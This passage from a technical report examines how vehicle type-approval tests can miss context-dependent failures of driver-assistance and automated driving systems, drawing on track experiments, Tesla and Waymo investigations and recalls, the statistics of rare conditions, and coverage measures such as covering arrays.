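Standard tests are unlikely to reveal failures related to pedestrians' clothing. Testing organisations use mannequins that meet a common specification, so that the target resembles a person to every kind of sensor. Kidd and Spivey suspect that this encourages manufacturers to develop software for a narrow range of appearances, and they recommend testing with more varied clothing. An EU authority may vary the "type of target" and could treat clothing as part of it, but it could equally well replace the pedestrian with a cyclist. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*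 (2025) that some manufacturers need to adjust their systems.

Kidd and Spivey left open whether real work clothing, with its strips on bright fluorescent fabric, has the same effect. AAA, the American motoring association, tested such clothing later in 2025. Its robotic pedestrian crossed in front of cars travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h), by day and by night (Carrier Management, 2025). The pedestrian wore either ordinary clothes or an outfit that meets the highest class of the US standard for high-visibility clothing. At night, the high-visibility outfit's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news item from the association of state highway officials.

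The cars in AAA's 2019 tests avoided none of the night-time collisions, while those in its 2025 tests avoided 60 per cent. Findings about one generation of cars can therefore become outdated within a few years.

### Rain on the windscreen

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested four 2020 crossovers in simulated rain: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. Each car drove towards a soft dummy of a stationary car while a nozzle sprayed water over the windscreen. The cars hit the dummy in 17 per cent of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33 per cent at 35 mph (56 km/h). In a separate lane-keeping test, they crossed the lane marking in 69 per cent of runs with simulated rain.

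The researchers repeated the braking test after dirtying the windscreen with insects and soil, and no car hit the dummy at either speed. The cars could therefore stop for this target, and water on the glass most likely caused the collisions in the earlier test.

The experiment tested only how rain obscures the camera. Automotive Testing Technology International reported that the spray did not reach the road or the tyres, so the cars braked with full grip. With the decelerations used earlier, 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, the braking distance from 35 mph increases from about 17 m to about 31 m. A car that stopped just short of the dummy in AAA's test might therefore have hit it on a wet road. However, the spray may have obscured the camera more than an ordinary shower would, so AAA's percentages do not estimate collision rates in real rain.

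AAA pointed out that most car manufacturers and safety organisations specify ideal weather in their tests of driver assistance. This makes the tests easier to repeat because fewer factors vary, but it meant that the usual tests left out rain, which drivers often encounter.

### Glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into poor-visibility crashes of Tesla vehicles using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the camera image has deteriorated. NHTSA is investigating whether this software fails to detect the deterioration and warn the driver.

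NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD started with four crashes. By 18 March 2026 the agency had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). That day it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

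Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation almost a year later, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

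NHTSA sent Tesla further questions on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which described glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" in driving. It asked how far away the system can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These figures would come closer to a paired test than the crash reports do, because they compare the same system under different conditions. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

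The letter defines reduced visibility by its effect on the system, as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the software from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights. Low sun may count for one camera but not for another with better exposure control. Whether a road had reduced visibility in this sense therefore depends on the car, and a tester cannot determine it from a weather report.

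Tesla got an extension to 23 September for eight of its answers (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The analysis was apparently still open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it without reporting an outcome. There was no news of a recall or closure by early December 2026.

The same article shows how hard it can be to decide which crashes belong in such an investigation. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that FSD was on and that he or she had been asleep. Flares and flashing lights could have impaired the cameras, but investigators had not confirmed that the cameras had failed or that FSD was active at the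 moment of impact.

With driver assistance, a driver who notices the glare can still brake. An ADS has to detect on its own when its sensors no longer work well enough. A test of this ability has to include conditions that impair the sensors.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi operated by Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h). Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but drove on. The water then swept it into a creek, as SFist (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026).

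According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, the vehicles may slow down but not stop when they detect a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross.

In this case, the car's perception worked well enough to detect the danger, but the car responded to the conditions by slowing down when it should have stopped. An authority that checks only whether a vehicle changes its behaviour in bad weather, as the EU rules require, could have recorded the slower speed as a success unless it had specified beforehand that the car should stop.

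The defect also seems to depend on both water and a fast road. Waymo described it only for higher-speed roads, and if its cars do stop for water on slower ones, a test in a flooded side street would not have revealed the problem. However, SFist's report mentions videos of Waymo vehicles stalled on flooded streets in Austin, which gives some reason to doubt that they do stop on slower roads.

The flood was within the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's first measure, on the day of the incident, was to use weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further conditions from the system's approved scope of operation. This would have been unnecessary if those conditions had already been outside the ODD. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall.

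Waymo estimated that all the recalled systems had the defect, although it mentioned only one incident in its chronology. Production checks could not have revealed the defect, because every car matched the specification.

### School buses, closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's other recent recalls concern rare traffic situations, not weather or light. A stopped school bus is part of the traffic situation, so passing one illegally is not in itself context-dependent behaviour in the sense used here. It would be if the car stopped for the bus at noon and passed it at dusk, but no such pattern appears in the accounts of these cases.

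In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that displays flashing red lights. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's public schools six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo finished updating the software on more than 3,000 vehicles in November 2025 and recalled them in December.

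Most of the violations happened after the update, so in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Freeway roadworks caused similar failures. In April 2026, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the failures to software that sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the faulty program described earlier, because a sensible rule (avoid hazards) produced a dangerous result when another danger was present.

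All the affected vehicles had new software by 29 June. In November, however, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo had issued two further recalls, one again concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning police officers who direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

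The recall about police officers followed a collision. A Waymo vehicle had obeyed an officer's directions, but it did not stay stopped when an obstruction temporarily hid the officer. A test that kept the officer in full view would not have revealed this. Fog or glare might also hide an officer, so weather could trigger a weakness first seen in an unusual traffic situation.

### What these cases can show about type approval

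To prove that type-approval tests had missed a context-dependent behaviour, an investigator would need a system that had passed those tests, a failure inside its ODD, and a record showing that the tests had left out the condition that triggered the failure. None of the cases above meets all three requirements. The San Antonio flood comes closest, because it involved an ADS inside its ODD. But Waymo did not need type approval under US self-certification, so there was no approval test that could have missed the defect.

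The EU procedure might not have found the defect. The minimum tests include no flooded road, but the manufacturer must describe its measures against water. An assessor who read that the car slows down might have asked what it does when the water is too deep, and would then have found the defect from the documents, without a test. Another assessor might have accepted the description.

The track experiments are limited in a different way, because they tested automatic emergency braking, which assists a driver who is supposed to be watching. An ADS usually has more sensors and far more computing power, so the Honda's collision rate of 84 per cent cannot be used to estimate how often a driverless taxi would hit a pedestrian in a reflective jacket. The experiments do show that a change in conditions that looks harmless can stop a working system from responding, and that the effect of one condition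 can depend on another. Both could happen in any system whose software has to recognise people from sensor data. More sensors make it less likely that one condition disables all of them, but they would not have helped in San Antonio, where the car had detected the water.

The cases here do not include Waymo's behaviour at failed traffic lights or recalls of type-approved systems such as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a motorway system approved under UN Regulation No. 157. Neither subject has been checked for this report, so their omission does not mean that no such failures occurred.

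The road cases do not give failure rates either. NHTSA counted nine crashes in the Tesla investigation and is examining six more incidents that may be related, but it believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a rate would also require the distance driven in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those totals would not show how much of the driving took place in poor visibility.

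Waymo says its vehicles do better than comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduce crashes with injuries. That may well be true of its driving on average, but floods are too rare to affect the average much.

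## How likely is a test suite to miss such a behaviour?

A tester may never come across a condition as rare as a flooded road. The chance of missing it depends on how often it occurs, how many tests there are and how they are chosen. This chance is easy to calculate for tests drawn at random from everyday driving. Approval tests are not chosen at random, so the calculated chance is sometimes too low for them and sometimes too high, and needs correcting.

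### Random test hours and a fixed list

Suppose a vehicle completes *N* test hours, which a tester has drawn at random from all the hours in which vehicles of that type will operate. A triggering condition occurs in a share *p* of those operating hours, so one test hour misses it with a probability of 1 − *p*. If the hours are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all *N* hours miss the condition is:

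(1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the sun is at a certain low angle over standing water in one driving hour in 10,000, somebody who drives for an hour a day would meet this condition about once in 27 years. A test programme of 300 random hours would have about a 97 per cent chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of missing it. The programme would need about 30,000 hours for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. For any rare condition that occurs in a fraction *p* of driving hours, a 95 per cent chance requires about 3/*p* hours, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

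The table gives the chance that a random programme misses the condition altogether.

| Frequency of the condition | 300 test hours | 3,000 test hours | 30,000 test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour in 100 | 5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 hour in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 hour in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 hour in 100,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

If the tests instead come from a fixed list that omits low sun over standing water, *p* is zero and the chance of a miss is 100 per cent, however many times the laboratory runs the list. Repeating the tests only makes the results for the listed conditions more precise.

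### From a missed condition to a fatality rate

Suppose one encounter in 100 with the low sun and standing water ends in a death. The condition then adds 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶ fatalities per hour, or one per million hours of driving. In a footnote to its rules on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The vehicle's fatality rate would be ten times this criterion even if it caused no deaths in any other conditions.

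The criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is not binding. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and may use another metric if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. The rules also do not require anyone to demonstrate 10⁻⁷ by driving, which would be impractical before approval. By the same rule of thumb, showing at 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets the criterion would take 3 divided by 10⁻⁷, or about 30 million, hours without a fatality. A hundred test vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years. Driving 300 hours without a fatality shows only that the rate is below about one death per 100 hours, which is 100,000 times the criterion.

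Even a vehicle that meets the criterion would probably fail such a test. If its true fatality rate were half the permitted rate, it would have a 22 per cent chance of completing 30 million hours without a fatality.

### How far would a vehicle have to drive?

The best-known version of this argument uses miles instead of hours. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used statistics that engineers already applied when testing how long products last. Their formula is *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, where *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, *n* is the number of failure-free miles and *C* is the resulting confidence. This is one minus the miss formula, because *R*ⁿ is the chance that a vehicle with that failure rate drives *n* miles without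 failing.

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they do no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 vehicles, driving without a break at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h), would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. That is 11 million hours, fewer than the 30 million above, because at this speed the American rate corresponds to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, a less strict limit than the European criterion.

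The 275 million miles are a minimum, enough only if no fatality occurs. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20 per cent, the testers would have to observe about 96 fatalities, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or some 400 years of driving. Injuries and minor crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles can be enough to demonstrate an acceptable rate for those. Test driving can therefore reveal a vehicle that often has minor collisions, but not one that kills somebody every million hours.

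When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's fleet now has about 4,500 vehicles. A fleet of that size would complete 30 million hours in less than two years at ten hours a day per vehicle. But a manufacturer that needs approval before sale cannot first collect those hours from customers' driving, and a software update may change the behaviour measured during those hours.

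### Estimating the remaining risk with less driving

ISO 21448 contains an example of the same calculation. The amount of driving required without a hazardous event is −ln(*α*)/*A*, where *A* is the highest acceptable rate and *α* is the accepted chance of passing a system that exceeds it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard uses 67 per cent confidence in its example but prescribes no level. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 67 per cent confidence requires about 11 million hours and 99 per cent about 46 million. Lowering the confidence level is the easiest way to shorten testing, but it does not make the vehicle safer, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that an unjustified reduction could count as negligence.

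They assessed ten approaches to reducing the amount of road testing and found that none was free of substantial shortcomings or could replace it completely. One of them suits context-dependent behaviour particularly well. It splits the rate of a hazardous behaviour into two factors:

rate of the behaviour = frequency of the trigger × chance of the behaviour when the trigger occurs

Weather records might show how often a condition occurs, and tests under that condition might show how likely an encounter is to be fatal. If low sun and standing water coincide in one hour in 10,000, the tester has to show that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 is fatal to keep the added risk below 10⁻⁷ per hour. This takes about 3,000 successful runs under that condition instead of 30 million hours on the road. If each of the two estimates has 95 per cent confidence, the combined result has at least 90 per cent.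 However, the runs must resemble real encounters, and the method works only for a condition that somebody has already identified. A single condition would also use up the entire allowance of 10⁻⁷ meant for all the vehicle's driving.

Near misses can provide information sooner than collisions. In extreme value analysis, engineers measure how close a vehicle comes to a collision in many situations, fit a statistical distribution to the closest cases and estimate how often the distance would shrink to zero. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which this method produced collision rates consistent with accident statistics after much less driving, though the results depended heavily on the measure of closeness. The method suits gradual faults, such as a camera that detects pedestrians a little later as the rain gets heavier, but not the faulty program described earlier. That vehicle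 brakes normally in glare or over standing water alone and not at all when both occur, so no near misses precede the collision.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Other recent work considers the conditions or failures still missing from the tests. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate of 1953, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. A tester could likewise sort 300 test hours by their combination of weather, light and road surface. If 15 combinations each occurred in only one hour, there would be about a 5 per cent chance (15/300) that the next hour brings a new combination. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions that appear in the data, but too rarely for a reliable result.

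*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next use of a system produces a kind of failure not yet observed. A developer can check this limit after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough, whereas checking an ordinary confidence limit repeatedly would make the stated confidence too high. Li and colleagues tried the method on artificial data and on records of AI coding assistants, not on vehicles.

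The method still needs millions of hours. If a vehicle has completed *N* random tests without any failure, no valid limit at 95 per cent confidence can be lower than about 3/*N*, as in the simple formula. Li and colleagues also note that, without assumptions, nobody can guarantee a useful limit in advance, because the failures may be spread over a very large number of rare kinds. Their basic method requires tests drawn at random from real use. An extension allows a different selection if the developer knows how it differs from real use, but it cannot correct for a condition that had no chance of being selected.

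Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combine chosen and random tests because they consider predetermined scenarios insufficient on their own and testing by mileage alone impractical. The vehicle first takes a test similar to a human driving test, in predefined scenarios. It then drives in simulated everyday traffic, where the testers make dangerous events more frequent and correct the crash rate to account for this.

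This combination makes sense, but the random part would not find failures caused by glare blinding a camera. Liu and colleagues describe the driving environment by the positions, speeds and actions of the road users, and they assume that the vehicle's functions work properly. They therefore vary the traffic situation *s* but not the conditions *c*. Testers could add weather to the simulation, but they would need to know how often each condition occurs and how it affects the sensors.

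Liu and colleagues also object to concentrating on rare cases. They cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but it does not show that unusual conditions are safe. If such conditions accounted for 10 per cent of the crashes and only 1 per cent of the driving time, crashes would be 11 times as frequent per hour in them as in ordinary driving.

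### Tests chosen by experts

An EU authority asks for tests of specific points that arise from the manufacturer's documents, rather than drawing tests at random. It must also include situations that are critical for perception or decisions, such as objects that are difficult to detect. This makes the tests far less likely to miss conditions that experts recognise as dangerous. If there is an even chance that an assessor will think of low sun over standing water and include it, that condition is as likely to be covered as it would be in 6,900 hours of random testing.

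Letting experts choose the test conditions raises the chance of missing a behaviour that appears only under conditions they consider harmless, possibly to 100 per cent. For example, an assessor looking for difficult cases might well choose black clothes and never try the reflective strips that made the Mazda fail in the IIHS experiment. Random driving at night would eventually have included a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

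Nobody can calculate the chance that an assessor will think of a condition, whereas *p* determines the chance that random tests will include it. Betschinske and colleagues note that results from scenario tests can't be directly converted into a number of miles on the road. An authority can therefore say how many chosen tests a vehicle has passed, but not what fatality rate this demonstrates. As the table shows, a few hundred hours of random testing would not solve the problem, so an authority with a small budget should spend most of it on chosen tests and vary some of their conditions at random.

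### Seasons and places

The formula also assumes that test hours are independent, but the weather in one hour is usually similar to the weather in the next. Suppose the dangerous condition occurs on one day in 10,000 and lasts all day. If the testers drive for ten hours on each of 30 days, they have 300 hours of testing but only 30 chances to encounter it. The chance of missing it rises from 97 to 99.7 per cent. Testing for one hour on each of 300 randomly chosen days would lower it to 97 per cent again.

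A short test programme can be even more likely to miss such a behaviour. If low sun and standing water coincide mainly in late autumn, tests in July will miss the combination however many hours they last, even though the type approval also covers driving in November.

Clustering lowers the chance of a miss if the tester knows where and when to look. If all the dangerous hours fall on autumn evenings that make up 2 per cent of the year's driving, the condition occurs in one of every 200 hours on those evenings. A programme of 300 hours chosen at random from those evenings would have a 22 per cent chance of missing it. To choose those evenings, the tester needs to know only that glare and wet roads are common at that time of year, and need not know about the fault in the software.

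### Encounters without a visible failure

A test can meet the dangerous condition without showing the failure, for example because the crossing is empty, and this always raises the chance of a miss. If the failure shows in a share *q* of encounters with the condition, the chance of a miss becomes (1 − *pq*)ᴺ. If one encounter in 100 is fatal, testers would need about 3 million random hours for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fatal outcome, compared with 30,000 hours for the same chance of meeting the condition.

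But testers can look for late braking instead of waiting for a death. If the vehicle brakes noticeably late in half of its encounters with the condition, about 60,000 hours of random driving are enough to observe this. If testers create the condition deliberately, with a dummy on the crossing, they have a 97 per cent chance of seeing late braking at least once in five runs. To recognise the braking as late, they need a matching run in good conditions for comparison. A failure that occurs in only one run in 100 would still take about 300 runs to observe, far more than a laboratory is likely to do for one combination of weather and traffic.

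### Evidence beyond the test count

A safety case includes design analysis, component tests and the manufacturer's own driving as well as the authority's tests, and the authority also spot-checks the argument. All this lowers the chance of missing such a behaviour. For example, an engineer who reads the rules in the faulty program could find the gap between camera and radar without any driving.

Some arguments in a safety case can also make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose glare disables the camera in one hour in 100 and standing water disables the radar in one hour in 100. A manufacturer that treats these failures as independent will calculate that they coincide in one hour in 10,000. But the sun often comes out after a shower, and if a tenth of the hours with glare also have standing water, both sensors fail in one hour in 1,000, ten times as often. Betschinske and colleagues accept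 redundancy as a reason for less testing only if an analysis of the design rules out such shared causes or the statistics allow for them.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises a more fundamental objection. Under ISO 21448, engineers repeatedly look for triggering events, correct the system and add what they found to their catalogue. The paper points out that this may become too expensive if there are very many triggering events and each is very rare. Suppose that 1,000 different conditions each occur in one hour in 10 million. Together they are as frequent as the single condition in the earlier example, so 30,000 random hours would again produce about three encounters. Those encounters would probably reveal the whole problem if there were only one condition, but here the engineers could correct only the three they had met, leaving about 997.

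## Which coverage measures would show what was left out?

Engineers who have corrected three rare triggering conditions cannot tell whether ten or a thousand others remain. To measure coverage, they list what the tests could include, such as every kind of weather in the operational design domain (ODD), and count how many of those items the tests have covered. The EU rules require "sufficient" coverage without naming a measure, and the choice of measure largely determines which gaps become visible.

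Alexander, Hawkins and Rae argued in 2015 that a useful coverage measure should be a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100 per cent in practice (cited in de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, 2024). The number of kilometres driven does not qualify because it has no upper limit, and the number of failures found does not qualify because nobody knows the total number of failures.

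### Turning the ODD into a list

The ODD taxonomy in ISO 34503 provides the headings for such a list, and a companion standard, ISO 34504, provides matching tags for scenarios. Rain intensity and the height of the sun vary continuously, so nobody can test every value. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers have to divide each continuous factor into a finite set of values, often called bins. The table gives an example list for the pedestrian crossing, with eight factors of four values each.

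| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | low, ahead | low, behind | high | hidden |
| Road surface | dry | damp | wet | standing water |
| Rain | none | light | moderate | heavy |
| Fog | none | thin | moderate | dense |
| Lane markings | clear | worn | partly covered | absent |
| Pedestrian's clothing | dark | white | reflective jacket | reflective strips |
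| Background | dark | bright | patterned | same colour as clothing |
| Pedestrian steps out at | 15 m | 30 m | 45 m | 60 m |

The simplest measure is the share of these 32 values that occur in at least one test. Four tests, one for each column, are enough to reach 100 per cent. The faulty program that ignores the camera in glare and the radar over standing water would pass all four, because no test combines glare with standing water. The first has glare on a dry road, and the fourth has standing water with the sun hidden.

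Wide bins can also hide failures. Suppose "low" means any height from 0 to 20 degrees, and the camera fails only between 4 and 8 degrees. A test at 15 degrees covers the bin but misses the failure. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes testing both edges of every bin where feasible, but tests at 0 and 20 degrees would miss this failure too.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a rule for when to stop dividing bins: the system's failure rate should probably be the same for all samples from one bin. He admits that testers with realistic resources can hardly achieve this systematically. They would also need to know roughly where the system fails before drawing the bins, which is what they run the tests to find out. In practice they can start with physical knowledge, such as the angles at which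 sunlight enters the lens, and divide a bin further when two tests inside it give different results.

Coverage measures also need bins for road layouts. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that routes chosen at random are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently. Testers can sort the junctions on a map by layout and check which kinds the routes have included.

### Does the recorded driving cover the ODD?

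Many test scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, so anything missing from the recordings can also be missing from the tests. De Gelder and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, therefore ask separately whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD and whether they capture everything relevant in the recordings.

For the ODD, they give each scenario a category, such as "cut-in", and tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". Let *N*(*L*, *C*) be the number of scenarios of category *C* with tag *L*, and let *n* be the number the tester wants for each combination of tag and category. The coverage is:

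sum of min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) over all tags and categories / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

The minimum prevents a surplus of scenarios in one place from hiding a shortage elsewhere. Suppose a database has one category, pedestrian crossings, and two tags, low sun and wet road. The tester wants ten scenarios for each tag but has 40 in low sun and four on a wet road. Coverage is then (10 + 4)/(10 × 2 × 1), or 70 per cent.

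Further measures show how much of the recorded driving the scenarios capture. One is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Another is the share of relevant road users, such as all vehicles within a certain distance, that play a main part in at least one scenario. A stricter version also checks whether the scenarios include each road user for the whole time it is relevant.

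De Gelder and colleagues tried these measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Each of their 18 tags occurred in at least ten scenarios of every category, so tag coverage was 100 per cent for *n* = 10. Coverage fell for larger *n* because some categories were rare. For example, the recordings included 102,308 cases of following a vehicle at steady speed but only 819 of merging between two other vehicles.

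The scenarios covered only about 75 per cent of the recorded moments. In the rest, no other vehicle's behaviour matched any of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this coverage to 100 per cent. The scenarios covered all road users only when the count was limited to vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 m ahead. The share covered dropped when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind, which few of the categories involve.

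The 18 tags cover types of vehicle, positions, speeds and manoeuvres, but not weather or light, so coverage would still have been 100 per cent if the drones had recorded every scenario at noon in June. De Gelder and colleagues suggest calculating the measure separately for a set of environmental tags, which would reveal this gap. But the formula counts each tag on its own, so ten crossings in low sun and ten on a wet road give full coverage even if no crossing had both.

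The categories can also be too broad to be informative. De Gelder and colleagues warn that just two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every recorded moment. Software that detects scenarios that never happened can also raise the coverage percentage. An assessor therefore needs to see the categories and tags behind the percentage, and some of the recordings.

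Labelling thousands of hours of recordings by hand is expensive. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label which of 95 types of traffic conflict a recording contains. The model uses data that the vehicle's own perception software has already computed, which saves effort but can hide that software's failures. If glare makes the software miss a pedestrian, the model may also fail to label the encounter, and the coverage report will then omit it. Labels for weather and light should therefore come at least partly from independent sources, such as a weather station or a calculation of the sun's position.

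### Disturbances of traffic, perception and motion

A list of conditions does not specify how each one could cause harm. ISO 34502, a standard for evaluating safety with scenarios, sorts the causes of critical situations into disturbances of traffic (such as a vehicle cutting in), perception (such as glare) and vehicle motion (such as a slippery surface). According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to motorways and similar limited-access roads, and developers use it while building the system.

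The division helps an assessor notice when a suite has dozens of cut-ins but no perception disturbances, as in the motorway case study. It could mislead someone who tests each group separately. Water on the road belongs to two of the groups because it reflects sunlight into the camera and lengthens the braking distance. The vehicle may still stop in time if glare delays its detection of the pedestrian by half a second on a dry road, or if it detects the pedestrian on time on a wet one. Only a test that combines glare and a wet road with a pedestrian on the crossing shows whether the vehicle has enough distance left.

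ISO 34505 covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. BSI says its scope includes criteria such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, and the coverage of requirements and of the operating domain. The scope does not set a coverage percentage for an authority to adopt.

### Pairs, triples and covering arrays

A measure has to count combinations to show that glare and standing water were never tested together. *Improved Strength Four Covering Arrays with Three Symbols* (2015) defines *t*-way coverage as the number of different combinations of *t* values in the tests, divided by the number of all such combinations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives that total as *C*(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ for *k* factors of *v* values each, where *C*(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors out of *k*.

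The eight factors in the table form 28 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 possible pairs of values, which makes 448 value pairs in total. A single test includes 28 of them, so a small suite can cover many value pairs even though there are 65,536 combinations of all eight factors.

| Factors combined | Combinations in total | Combinations in one test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
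| 1 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 448 | 28 | at least 16 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 56 | at least 64 |
| 4 | 17,920 | 70 | at least 256 |
| 6 | 114,688 | 28 | at least 4,096 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |

Any two factors with four values each have 16 pairs of values, and one test can include only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. The true minimum for the whole suite may be higher. A suite that includes every *t*-way combination is called a covering array, and the smallest size of such an array is generally unknown, according to NIST. Engineers therefore use programs that search for small arrays, such as ACTS and PICT, which are both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

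Suppose an authority can run only 24 tests. Even if they include every pair, they contain at most 24 × 56 = 1,344 triples, or 37.5 per cent of the total. For combinations of four factors, the limit is about 9 per cent. Twenty-four tests chosen at random from the table would include, on average, about 79 per cent of the pairs and 31 per cent of the triples. Careful selection can therefore include every pair, but with so few tests it improves little on random selection for triples.

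Dividing factors into finer bins usually adds more tests than including extra factors. The size of a covering array grows roughly in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *k*, as NIST explains, where *v* is the number of values per factor, *t* is the number of factors covered in combination and *k* is the total number of factors. If the tester doubles the values per factor from four to eight, covering all pairs takes about four times as many tests and covering all triples about eight times as many. Doubling the number of factors from eight to 16 adds only about a third. Including a factor that may turn out not to matter, such as the pedestrian's clothing, therefore adds few tests.

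The count also produces a list of the missing combinations, which is more useful than a percentage. An authority could run the calculation on the manufacturer's test log and request a specific missing test, such as low sun over standing water. It would first have to remove impossible pairs, such as heavy rain on a dry open road. The manufacturer should have to justify each removal, because an untested combination no longer lowers the score once it is deleted as "impossible".

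When a test in a covering array fails, the cause could be any of its 28 pairs of conditions or a larger combination. The tester can compare the failed test with those that passed, then change one factor at a time to create a series of paired tests. If the vehicle fails to stop when the sun is visible and the road is wet, but stops when either the sun is hidden or the road is dry, the likely trigger is the combination of visible sun and wet road.

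### How many factors does a failure need?

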